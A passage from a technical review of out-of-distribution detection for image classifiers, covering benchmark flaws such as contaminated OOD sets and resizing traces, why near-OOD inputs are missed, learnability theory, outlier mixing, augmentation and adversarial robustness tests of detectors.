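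Other groups have built benchmarks for new domains, such as *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) for medical images and ICONIC-444 for industrial inspection. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) reports that detectors that do well on natural photographs often do much worse on these two benchmarks. A ranking from ImageNet is therefore a poor basis for choosing a detector for a hospital or a factory.

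### Familiar objects in OOD images

An OOD image should contain no object from the training classes, even in the background. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet and found that many contained such objects. Some images came from categories that overlap with an ImageNet class, such as hayfields, which contain the class *hay*. Others included an object from a training class incidentally, such as a plate in a picture of a table knife.

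A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a share $q$ of an OOD set really shows ID objects, and a perfect detector scores those images like any other ID images. At the usual threshold it accepts 95% of them, and in the AUROC it ranks each of them above a random ID image only half the time:

$$\text{FPR95} = 0.95\,q, \qquad \text{AUROC} = 1-\frac{q}{2}$$

The shares below are those that Bitterwolf and colleagues found, and the last two columns follow from the formulas.

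| OOD set | Images with ID objects (%) | FPR95 of a perfect detector (%) | AUROC of a perfect detector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5 | 56.5 | 70.3 |
| Species (animals, plants, fungi) | 57.0 | 54.2 | 71.5 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 | 39.5 | 79.2 |
| Textures | 25.6 | 24.3 | 87.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 4.7 | 97.6 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 | 2.4 | 98.8 |

A detector can beat these limits only by failing to recognise familiar objects, so contamination penalises better models. One photograph shows an OOD animal, a flying fox, in front of oranges, which are in-distribution. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, and the test counted this as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 misidentified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was low enough that it rejected the image, and the test counted this as a success.

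When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their sample of Species, the transformer's FPR95 fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis score, so contamination had hidden part of the difference between the two scores. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent errors on Species were images that contained in-distribution objects.

SSB-hard is still half of OpenOOD's near-OOD group for ImageNet. If OpenOOD's version has about the same share of ID objects, a perfect detector would average only about 90% across SSB-hard and a second dataset with no ID objects. ASH's 78.2% would then be closer to the best possible score than a comparison with 100% suggests.

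The clean second set is NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), built by Bitterwolf and colleagues. They chose candidate classes, mostly species, and used dictionaries and biological references to check that none fell under any ImageNet class name. They then inspected every image, with a transformer's top five predictions on screen to remind them of the 1,000 classes, and removed any that showed, or might have shown, an ID object. This left 5,879 images in 64 classes. Because they picked the classes to be difficult and varied, an average over NINCO doesn't predict the error rate in any particular use. Each class has only about 92 images, so an FPR95 near 50% for a single class has a margin of error of about 10 points. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a larger hand-checked alternative, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images in 637 classes.

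The reverse mistake is to call a training class OOD. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) tested a detector on scanned documents with memos as the OOD class and got an AUROC of 32.6%, far below chance. The training data included memos, so the detector correctly scored them as in-distribution. Removing the memos from the training data and retraining the network raised the AUROC to 91.1%.

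A warning sign of this fault is that a simple classifier trained with labels separates the "OOD" class perfectly, while no detector fitted to ID data alone gets above 65%. Balachandran found this pattern in only one of 24 common dataset pairs, with CIFAR-100 as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, and attributed it to the difficulty of that pair. The fault therefore seems rare when the two datasets come from different sources. It is more likely when somebody splits one dataset into known and unknown classes.

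### Traces of resizing

Resizing can leave traces in real OOD photographs, as it does in generated outliers, and crude methods leave jagged edges. Tack and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, showed how easily these give an image away. Their score uses no network. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels and compares the total with the average for training images:

$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{neighbours}} (x_i - x_j)^2, \qquad S(x) = \big|\mathrm{TV}(x) - \overline{\mathrm{TV}}_{\text{train}}\big|$$

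With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, this score had an AUROC of 95.7% on a popular resized version of the LSUN scenes and 90.5% on resized ImageNet photographs. When Tack and colleagues remade both sets with a better resizing method, the AUROCs fell to 44.1% and 52.8%. A high AUROC on the old versions is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises new classes.

Trained detectors also benefit from these traces. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) resized the LSUN scenes in several ways and found that existing detectors had unusually low FPR95 with the crudest method, which copies single pixels without blending them.

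OpenOOD leaves out the two faulty sets. But the pixel score also reached 85.9% on house numbers, which are in OpenOOD's far-OOD group for CIFAR. This is probably because house numbers have less fine detail than most photographs, not because of resizing. A detector therefore needs to score considerably higher than 86% on house numbers before the result is evidence that it recognises anything about the content.

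Even careful resizing may leave traces of which collection an image came from. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) discuss an experiment in which people and networks had to tell which of three web collections a photograph came from. Human experts were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, while a network with only 7,000 parameters was right 72% of the time. Saleknia and Sabokrou attribute much of the gap to differences in original image size, which leave traces even after uniform resizing. When they grouped images by content instead, they could barely separate the collections. A detector could use the same traces to tell ID from OOD photographs. The safest near-OOD images therefore come from the same collection as the ID images, as CIFAR-100 does for CIFAR-10.

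### Averages that hide a failure

Suppose two detectors have the following AUROCs on five far-OOD sets and one near-OOD set. The numbers are invented.

| OOD set | Detector A (%) | Detector B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 90 | 98 |
| House numbers | 92 | 97 |
| Textures | 91 | 98 |
| Scenes | 89 | 98 |
| Noise | 93 | 99 |
| Related objects (near-OOD) | 80 | 60 |
| Average of all six | 89.2 | 91.7 |
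| Median of all six | 90.5 | 98.0 |
| Average of the two group averages | 85.5 | 79.0 |

B has the higher overall average, but it is close to guessing on the only set that resembles the training classes. The median does not reflect this failure because it ignores how bad the worst result is. Giving the two groups equal weight puts A ahead, but the two group averages are the most informative summary, at 91 and 80 for A and 98 and 60 for B.

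This also happens with real results. Across OpenOOD's five ImageNet sets, CIDER would average 82.9% and MSP 81.5%, although CIDER is 7 points worse on the near-OOD sets.

An average can also hide failures within a single test set. On NINCO, the detector with the lowest average FPR95 still accepted 98% of the images in one class as in-distribution. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the result for every class.

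They also recommend 17 tests made of simple synthetic images, such as plain black or white frames, which a broken camera might produce. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images, and they report the number of failures separately instead of including it in an average. The tests revealed serious faults in the Mahalanobis score, which failed several of them on at least 21 of the 26 networks. With a ConvNeXt network trained only on ImageNet, it accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP accepted none.

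### Tuning on outliers that resemble the test

A detector's settings can carry information about the test outliers. According to Zhang and colleagues, several well-known detectors were originally tuned on the same outliers used to test them, including Lee and colleagues' multi-layer Mahalanobis score and Kong and Ramanan's OpenGAN.

Under OpenOOD's rules, the multi-layer score and OpenGAN both did badly on CIFAR-10. The multi-layer score had a far-OOD AUROC of 73.9%, well below the single-layer version's 89.7%. OpenGAN had 54.6%, with a standard deviation of 15.5 points over three runs. This result doesn't support Kong and Ramanan's earlier report that OpenGAN worked with validation outliers from a different source. Differences in networks and code may explain part of both drops.

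In their work on medical and industrial images, Krumpl and colleagues examined where such settings fail. They fitted the weights that the Mahalanobis score gives to four blocks of a network, tuning on a different OOD set each time. The early layers got the most weight on one medical benchmark, the middle layers on another, and the late layers on ImageNet. The weights differed even between SSB-hard and NINCO, which are both near-OOD sets for the same classifier.

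Training outliers raise the same concern. Outlier exposure had by far the best near-OOD result on CIFAR-100, but on far-OOD data it was 7 points behind RotPred, which uses no outliers. Zhang and colleagues explain that the training outliers resemble TinyImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets.

OpenOOD's rule keeps the tuning and test images separate by class, but allows both to come from the same collection. The tuning images come from TinyImageNet for the CIFAR tests and from OpenImage-O for the ImageNet tests, and each collection also supplies a test set. Settings that suit a collection's image quality could therefore also help on its test set.

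### Classes that a pretrained model has seen

CLIP, like Stable Diffusion, learned from web images of nearly everything, so it has usually seen the "unknown" classes in a test. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) calls this OOD information leakage and notes that it is unavoidable in tests with common objects. ID test images can also appear in the training data. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that a CLIP model was more accurate on ImageNet test images that had been in its training data. If the model were also more confident on those images, detection would look easier than it is.

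Exposure to the OOD classes during pretraining doesn't always help. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) found that transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K were the best detectors on NINCO, while CLIP pretraining often brought little benefit. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that ImageNet-21K pretraining didn't help substantially more with the NINCO classes that also occur in ImageNet-21K. Better features in general may explain most of the gain, rather than familiarity with those classes. SSB-hard is a more doubtful test for these networks, since all its classes come from ImageNet-21K.

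### Results from a single kind of network

Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 ResNet-50 networks and found that the best detector depends on the training recipe. It also depends on the architecture. ASH and ReAct were the two best post-hoc detectors on OpenOOD's ResNet-50, but both did much worse on vision transformers.

Errors in the training labels can also change how detectors rank. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested 20 post-hoc detectors on 396 classifiers covering three architectures and many levels of label noise. With clean CIFAR-10 labels, the Mahalanobis score beat k-NN, 96.1% to 93.6%. With human labels, 9% of which were wrong, k-NN beat the Mahalanobis score, 90.1% to 87.9%. Benchmarks use carefully labelled data, so they favour detectors that depend on accurate labels.

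Most of the detectors that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested also had trouble telling OOD images from misclassified ID images, as MSP did on the 56 networks. An accurate classifier misclassifies few ID images, so the overall AUROC hardly reflects this weakness.

### A protocol

The following steps would avoid most of these problems in a test of a new method on photographs.

1. **Choose the sets.** Use at least two near-OOD and three far-OOD sets. Make one of the near-OOD sets by holding back classes from the ID collection, and delete them from all training data. Add restyled ID images, which the detector should accept, and the synthetic images of Bitterwolf and colleagues.
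2. **Inspect them.** Look for ID objects in 400 random images from each OOD set, and clean or replace any set with more than a few percent. Then run the pixel score of Tack and colleagues. If it reaches 80% on a set, that set is weak evidence about new classes.
3. **Tune elsewhere.** Take the tuning outliers from a collection that supplies no test set. Fix every setting before running the final test, and run that test once.
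4. **Train several networks.** Use two architectures and two recipes, one plain and one with label smoothing and mixed images. Three seeds for each combination make 12 networks, and every post-hoc detector can share them.
5. **Include simple baselines.** Run MSP, energy and k-NN on the same networks. For a method with generated outliers, also train with the same loss on plain noise, on real outliers and, where the loss allows it, on no outliers at all. In the VOS experiments, noise alone gave almost half of the gain. If the method uses a pretrained model, at least one baseline should use it too.

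Three seeds are enough to show that a method is unstable, but too few to rank two methods with similar scores. If each method's AUROC has a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, the difference between their three-run averages has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A lead of less than 3 points could easily be chance. With ten seeds, a lead of about 2 points would be meaningful.

Researchers should report FPR95 as well as AUROC and say which group they count as positive. They should give separate results for near-OOD and far-OOD inputs, for each class and for the worst set, along with the number of failed synthetic tests. The same table should include the time and memory the detector needs, and classification accuracy on both ordinary and restyled images, because some training methods lower accuracy. For a deployed detector, the most practical figure is the share of alarms that would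 be correct at the expected proportion of OOD inputs.

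## Why inputs close to the training classes are missed

On near-OOD data, most of the training methods described so far do no better than MSP on an ordinary classifier, and several do worse. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues compared methods using the same architecture and test images within each benchmark. The table gives their AUROCs in percent, with near-OOD before far-OOD.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
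|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Energy | 80.9 / 79.8 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| k-NN | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| VOS | 80.9 / 81.3 | 82.5 / 91.0 | – |
| NPOS | 78.4 / 82.3 | 79.4 / 94.5 | – |
| CIDER | 73.1 / 80.5 | 80.6 / 90.7 | 69.0 / 92.2 |
| Outlier exposure (real outliers) | 88.3 / 81.4 | 84.8 / 89.0 | – |

On ImageNet-200, k-NN, VOS, NPOS and CIDER all do better than MSP on far-OOD data and worse on near-OOD data. On the full ImageNet, k-NN scores about 5 points higher than MSP on far-OOD data and about 5 points lower on near-OOD data. For CIDER, both differences are about 7 points.

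VOS beats MSP on near-OOD data only for CIFAR-100, by 0.7 points, and the energy score does equally well there without virtual outliers. On CIFAR-10, CIDER and NPOS both beat MSP on near-OOD data, but k-NN on an ordinary network does about as well, so their training methods add almost nothing to the score.

Outlier exposure is the only method in the table that clearly helps. It scores 8.0 points higher than MSP on CIFAR-100, where its training outliers resemble one of the test sets, and 1.5 points higher on ImageNet-200. It lowers classification accuracy by about half a point in each case.

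SynOOD, a newer method, generates images meant to lie just outside the training classes. It improved AUROC by 2.8 points with ImageNet as the ID data, but the test images showed species, scenery and textures, which mostly look unlike the training classes. This improvement may therefore be weak evidence of how well SynOOD detects near-OOD inputs.

### Features that the classifier never learned

A classifier learns features that separate its own classes, and its training does not reward features that would only distinguish a new class. This is the central argument of Li and colleagues' *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. Its confidence had almost exactly the same distribution on dogs as on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated dogs from trucks.

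Networks with two or three classes are an extreme case. A network with 1,000 classes needs many more features, and some of them will also distinguish new classes. To find out how many useful features are still missing, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled embeddings of both ID and OOD images from ImageNet-trained networks. They call this classifier the oracle, because a real detector has no such labels. If even the oracle confuses two groups of images, a detector that uses the same embeddings will probably confuse them too.

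The oracle could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of new classes described below. Even with DINOv2, a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect. The oracle is limited to a flat boundary and the features of one layer, so a more flexible classifier or an earlier layer might do better. Li and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the shortfall irreducible.

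Pretraining data also affects how well a network detects classes close to its training classes. In *OOD Augmentation May Be at Odds with Open-Set Recognition*, Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2022) trained small vision transformers on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and used the other four as OOD data. With MSP as the score, the AUROC was 82.0% after pretraining on computer-generated fractals and 90.0% after pretraining on ImageNet. The choice of pretraining data made almost no difference on handwritten digits and house numbers, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. ImageNet contains many animals and vehicles, so pretraining on it probably gave the network features that also suited the four missing CIFAR-10 classes.

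More data from the known classes does not supply such features. Some detectors measure uncertainty by how much several plausible versions of a model disagree. Li and colleagues tested one of these detectors on a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the versions became more alike and detection worsened, approaching that of a single model.

Training for compact classes may make the problem worse. Azizmalayeri and Rohban argue that contrastive training teaches a network to move every image, including images of unknown classes, towards the class it most resembles and away from the rest. They trained networks on 180 of the 200 TinyImageNet classes and plotted the embeddings of some of the others. Unknown classes gathered beside known ones after supervised contrastive training, but spread out more evenly after ordinary training. A two-dimensional plot is weak evidence,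 but ordinary training also gave higher AUROCs in five of six comparisons, all scored by MSP. This could help explain CIDER's poor near-OOD results.

### Features that the score cannot pick out

A detector can also miss a new class when the embedding contains the right feature, because a distance score includes every direction, and ordinary variation in the others can hide a large difference in one. Suppose an embedding has 512 directions, and an input from a new class lies 4 standard deviations from an ID class mean in one of them but is typical of ID inputs in the other 511.

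If the detector measured only that one direction, its AUROC would be 99.5%. With 32 directions, including the useful one, random variation in the other 31 lowers the AUROC to about 88%. With all 512, it falls to about 64%. Even then, the detector would almost always catch an input that lies 4 standard deviations out in 20 directions. This is one reason the same score can work well on far-OOD inputs, which differ from the training data in many ways, and badly on near-OOD inputs, which differ in few.

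Li and colleagues measured this effect with the Mahalanobis score. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to ID and OOD embeddings together, and kept whichever number of directions between 32 and 256 gave the best AUROC. This raised the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD by an average of more than 10 points across four networks. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle, which means those networks had learned most of the necessary features but the score wasn't using them.

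But choosing the directions this way requires OOD data. With one of the transformers, the 32 directions that helped on ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and plants. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, two existing scores meant to identify the useful directions from ID data alone, brought little or no improvement on the transformers.

### What synthetic outliers leave out

Outliers sampled in the embedding space cannot add a feature that the embeddings lack, so they do not help when a new class has the same embeddings as a known class.

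Even when the feature exists, the outliers may be too sparse for the network to learn where new classes lie, as the earlier calculation for 512 dimensions suggested. That could explain why VOS barely differs from the energy score on near-OOD data in the OpenOOD results.

The network can learn new features from generated images and real photographs because they pass through all of its layers during training. But they mainly help the network detect inputs similar to them, as Li and colleagues' experiment with keyboards and porcupines showed. Near-OOD detection would need outliers close to every training class, on all sides, which for 1,000 classes means a very large set.

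### Responding to style instead of class

Some near-OOD failures may have gone unnoticed because test images differed from the training data in style as well as class. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) presents a test set that removes most of the difference in style. Its new classes come from ImageNet-21K, ImageNet's parent collection, so both sets of images were gathered in the same way.

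They removed every class that was broader or narrower than an ImageNet class, such as "frozen dessert", which is broader than the ImageNet class ice cream. They also removed classes that people cannot tell apart in photographs. They left out all living things because these are organized inconsistently in the category tree. Choosing the classes by hand took 20 hours, and removing mislabelled images took another 6.

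Yang and colleagues then compared nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives average AUROCs for six of the detectors on OpenImage-O, which comes from a different collection, and on ImageNet-OOD.

| Detector | OpenImage-O (%) | ImageNet-OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| Largest logit | 87.9 | 80.5 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 |
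| k-NN | 76.0 | 59.3 |

ASH was 5.5 points better than MSP on OpenImage-O but 0.3 points worse on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the nine detectors beat MSP by as much as one point. The better scores on OpenImage-O may therefore come largely from differences between the two collections.

The largest logit had a small advantage over MSP because it gave higher ranks to ImageNet photographs that the network had misclassified. The two scores ranked the OOD images almost identically. Ranking the misclassified photographs higher raises the AUROC, since they count as ID, but it also makes the detector more likely to accept wrong answers.

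To compare the effects of style and class directly, Yang and colleagues treated sketches of ImageNet classes as ID data and ImageNet-OOD photographs as OOD. Every detector had an AUROC below 50%, including MSP at 46.4% and k-NN at 26.3%. k-NN therefore gave a sketch of a known class a higher OOD score than a photograph of an unknown class about three times out of four.

Energy, ViM and ReAct detected artistic renderings of ImageNet objects more easily than new classes, even when both were similarly far from the training photographs. Yang and colleagues made this comparison to check whether sketches were easier to detect simply because they were further away. Like sketches, the renderings change style but not class. A separate network was used to measure how far each image was from its nearest ImageNet image.

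Yang and colleagues found that just zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich made ViM score it as much less familiar, while the network's confidence barely changed. The network classified the original as an ostrich with almost 100% confidence and the zoomed-in version with 98%. ViM scored the original as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD images, but the zoomed-in version as more familiar than only 62% of them.

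They also ran the detectors on networks with random weights. Such networks have learned nothing about any class, so the detectors should perform at chance. They did on ImageNet-OOD, but they tended to flag blurred images as OOD and accept noisy ones. Some of their response to style therefore does not depend on learned classes.

ImageNet-OOD doesn't cover every kind of near-OOD input. It has no animals, so it doesn't test whether detectors flag a new breed of dog, and Yang and colleagues removed many close relatives of the training classes. Detectors might do even worse on those.

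### When the two distributions overlap

Perfect detection is sometimes impossible because some OOD inputs look almost the same as training inputs. Yang and colleagues point out that violas and violins are nearly indistinguishable in photographs, because the instruments differ mainly in size. If violins are a training class and violas are OOD, a detector that accepts violins will also accept many violas.

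Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. Let $\pi$ be the share of test inputs that are OOD. For a decision rule $h$, let $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ and $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ be its error rates on ID and OOD inputs. The overall error rate is

$$R_\pi(h) = (1-\pi)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \pi\,R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

Detection is learnable if some training method, using only ID data, gets as close as desired to the lowest possible $R_\pi$ as the training set grows. One method must do this for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration, and for every $\pi$. Fang and colleagues prove that learnability requires

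$$\min_h R_\pi(h) = (1-\pi)\min_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \pi\min_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

where the minimum means the lowest value that rules can approach. The condition says that a single rule can do as well on the mixture as two separate rules, one best for ID inputs and one best for OOD inputs.

Suppose, in one dimension, that ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and OOD inputs evenly between 1 and 3. Half of each group then falls between 1 and 2. A rule that accepts everything makes no errors on ID inputs, and a rule that flags everything makes none on OOD inputs, so the right-hand side is zero. But any single rule must either accept or flag each input between 1 and 2, so it makes errors on ID inputs, OOD inputs or both.

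If 10% of test inputs are OOD, accepting inputs in the overlap gives an error rate of 5% and flagging them gives 45%. If 90% are OOD, the two figures swap. The training data contain only ID inputs, so they look the same in both cases. A method that uses only those data cannot determine which rule has the lower error rate, however many examples it has.

AUROC depends on where OOD inputs lie, but not on their share of all inputs. Li and colleagues give an example in which ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A detector that knows the ID distribution exactly and flags improbable inputs has an AUROC of 85.5%. One that flags large values reaches 92.1%, the best possible here. If the OOD mean were −2 instead, the second detector's AUROC would fall to 7.9%. *On the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution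 Detection* (2024), an extended version of Fang and colleagues' paper, proves impossibility results for AUROC as well.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be unlearnable even when the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap. A finite training set doesn't show exactly where the ID region ends, and OOD inputs may begin just past that edge.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extend this negative result but also find conditions under which detection is learnable. One is that every OOD input lies more than a fixed distance $\tau$ from the ID region. Their method accepts exactly those inputs that no permitted OOD distribution could produce, given the training examples. Under this condition, it accepts any input within $\tau$ of a training example. This is the same rule as thresholding the k-NN radius at $\tau$ with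 $k=1$.

Such a detector never accepts an OOD input. As the training examples cover more of the ID region, it wrongly flags fewer ID inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri can state in advance how many examples are enough for a given error rate if the ID region has a limited size. Otherwise, the number depends on the unknown ID distribution.

Near-OOD inputs are harder to detect because the closer an input is to the ID region, the smaller the distance threshold $\tau$ must be, and the more training examples it takes to cover the region. In the worst case, halving $\tau$ in ten dimensions requires roughly $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as many examples.

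These theorems apply to whatever representation the detector uses. Pictures of dogs and cats hardly overlap as images, but their embeddings overlapped in Li and colleagues' network. A network that has not learned a distinguishing feature can therefore create overlap that was not in the data. Better features can remove this kind of overlap, but not overlap in the images themselves, as with photographs of violas and violins.

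### Mixing outliers with training images

Real outliers usually lie far from the training classes, and mixture outlier exposure (MixOE) tries to fill the space between them. It blends a training image with an outlier, and blends their targets in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x = m\,x_{\text{in}} + (1-m)\,x_{\text{out}}, \qquad \tilde y = m\,y_{\text{in}} + (1-m)\,\mathcal{U}$$

With ten classes and $m = 0.7$, the target is 0.73 for the true class and 0.03 for each of the others. Confidence should then fall gradually between a training image and an outlier, instead of staying high until just before the outlier.

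Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blend the logits of the two images instead of their pixels. They also add a consistency loss, which penalises the difference between the blended logits and the logits that the network gives the blended image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \big\|\,m f(x_{\text{in}}) + (1-m) f(x_{\text{out}}) - f(\tilde x)\,\big\|$$

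They trained classifiers of birds, aircraft and butterflies, holding back some classes of each as OOD data. They drew the training outliers from a large set of web images after removing these three subjects. The next table gives classification accuracy and then FPR95, in percent, for the distribution of $m$ that the original MixOE paper used.

| Method | Birds | Aircraft | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|---|
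| MixOE | 84.9 / 3.5 | 88.7 / 1.2 | 88.5 / 1.4 |
| MixOE with consistency loss | 79.6 / 0.4 | 89.2 / 0.5 | 87.6 / 1.6 |
| Blended logits | 82.8 / 12.8 | 85.8 / 5.9 | 89.1 / 3.5 |
| Blended logits with consistency loss | 81.5 / 0.8 | 89.2 / 0.0 | 87.6 / 1.0 |

Detection was worse with blended logits alone than with MixOE on all three subjects. Adding the consistency loss more than made up for this, but the loss works about as well with ordinary MixOE. Compared with plain MixOE, accuracy on birds fell 5.3 points when the loss was added to MixOE and 3.4 points when it was combined with blended logits, while accuracy on aircraft rose slightly in both cases.

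These low FPR95 figures mean that the network detects almost every unfamiliar bird, which is surprising because it misclassifies about 15% of familiar ones. The paper's results table also omits both an ordinary classifier and plain outlier exposure, so it does not show how much the mixing contributes.

OpenOOD's results for MixOE are much weaker. On CIFAR-100, MixOE's near-OOD AUROC was 81.0%, which is 0.7 points above MSP but below the 88.3% of plain outlier exposure, and it lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. On ImageNet-200, its AUROC was 0.7 points below MSP's and its accuracy was also slightly lower. These benchmarks use broader classes than bird species. They also don't include the consistency loss, so that method still needs an independent test.

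### Augmentations that blur the boundary

Most classifiers train on altered copies of their images, a practice called augmentation. Azizmalayeri and Rohban argue that some alterations, which their title calls "OOD augmentation", teach the network to accept inputs outside its classes. For example, a mirrored 2 looks rather like a 5. If 2 is a known digit and 5 is not, a network that learns to label mirrored 2s as 2 may also accept 5s.

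How unusual an alteration is can be measured by how well maximum softmax probability (MSP) separates altered images from the originals, on a network trained without augmentation. For CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 60% for cutout, which blanks out small squares, 73% for AutoAugment, which applies combinations of alterations selected for the dataset, and 90% for rotation.

They then trained a small transformer on six classes with different augmentations and tested MSP on the other four. The AUROCs are averages over five choices of classes.

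| Augmentation | Digits (%) | House numbers (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 98.5 | 94.2 | 76.8 |
| AutoAugment | 98.0 | 94.4 | 82.0 |
| Flips and rotation | 95.7 | 89.9 | 74.6 |
| Flips, rotation and AutoAugment | 94.6 | 86.6 | 79.5 |

Adding flips and rotation to AutoAugment lowered the AUROC in all three cases, by 7.8 points on house numbers. Accuracy on the known digits and house numbers was almost the same with every augmentation, so leaving out flips and rotation there sacrificed almost no accuracy. On CIFAR-10, cutout did worse than AutoAugment even though its images stay closer to the originals. Azizmalayeri and Rohban attribute this to overfitting, since cutout adds less variety.

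Well-chosen augmentation can also help on a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues tested ASH on ImageNet with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of the same image. Adding AugMix raised the near-OOD AUROC from 78.2% to 82.2%, the best result in their benchmark, and accuracy from 76.2% to 77.6%. They suggest that varied images make the network rely more on features of the object and less on accidental patterns. Extra variety alone doesn't produce the gain, since a method that repaints training images in other styles left ASH's AUROC unchanged and lowered accuracy to 74.7%.

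## Testing a detector with adversarial inputs

The tests so far use inputs that nobody has tampered with. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly to cause a mistake. A robustness test measures how well a detector separates ID from OOD inputs when an attacker can make such changes.

### The threat model

A threat model sets out what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. For image detectors, the usual rule is that no pixel value may change by more than a small limit $\epsilon$:

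$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 levels, so $\epsilon = 1/255$ allows a change of one level. The common limit for CIFAR images, 8/255, allows eight levels, or about 3% of the range. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) shows images before and after changes of this size, and the two versions look the same. Most tests give the attacker the network's weights, which is the hardest case for a detector.

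The attacker can have two aims, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, illustrate with road signs. One is to make an OOD input pass as ID. For example, the detector accepts an altered picture of a mailbox, and the classifier then labels it a stop sign. The other is to make an ID input look OOD, so that the detector rejects a real stop sign and the car does not respond to it. A test can alter the OOD inputs, the ID inputs or both. If it alters both, the robust AUROC is

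$$P\Big(\min_{\delta} S(x_{\text{out}}+\delta) > \max_{\delta'} S(x_{\text{in}}+\delta')\Big)$$

where both changes stay within $\epsilon$.

An attack cannot try every permitted change to an input, so it may miss the most damaging one. The measured robust AUROC is therefore an upper limit on the true value.

### Why the result can fall below chance

An attacker can push a detector's AUROC below 50%, the level expected from random guessing. Because the detector's scores depend on the image, the attacker can alter images so that out-of-distribution inputs tend to rank as more in-distribution than the in-distribution ones. Altering images doesn't affect random guesses, which don't depend on the image.

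In the earlier example, ID and OOD scores followed normal distributions with means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and flagging large values gave an AUROC of 92.1%. If a permitted change to an input can move its score by 1.5, an attacker who alters only the OOD inputs can lower their mean score to 0.5 and the AUROC to 63.8%. If the attacker also alters the ID inputs, their mean score rises to 1.5 and the AUROC falls to 24.0%. Flagging small values instead would not help, because the attacker would then raise the OOD scores and lower the ID scores.

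Azizmalayeri and colleagues point out that altering both groups in effect doubles the attacker's budget, and they consider it more realistic to alter one group at a time. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter controls that picture, but not the ordinary pictures other people send.

### Attacking the score instead of the label

Most research on adversarial inputs studies how to make a classifier predict the wrong class, but an attack that does this may hardly affect the detector. If the classifier labels an altered image of a cat as a dog with 99% confidence, MSP still accepts the image as ID. Testing the detector requires alterations chosen to change the OOD score.

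Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared attacks on the class label with attacks on the detection score, using OSAD, a defence its developers had tested only with label attacks. OSAD's AUROC on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 82.7%. Attacking the label lowered it to 81.3%, while attacking the score lowered it to 54.4%. Classification accuracy was lower under the label attack (41.9%) than under the score attack (77.7%).

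### Failure at one pixel level

Chen and colleagues attacked several standard detectors by altering both ID and OOD images by at most 1/255. One was Liang and colleagues' ODIN, which softens the softmax and slightly alters each image to raise the classifier's confidence before scoring it. The table gives the average AUROC over six OOD datasets before and after the attack.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Road signs (%) |
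|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 91.6 / 10.3 | 71.9 / 2.4 | 98.5 / 73.3 |
| ODIN | 93.9 / 28.5 | 83.6 / 21.0 | 98.8 / 75.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 88.5 / 32.5 | 70.9 / 17.9 | 98.3 / 70.5 |
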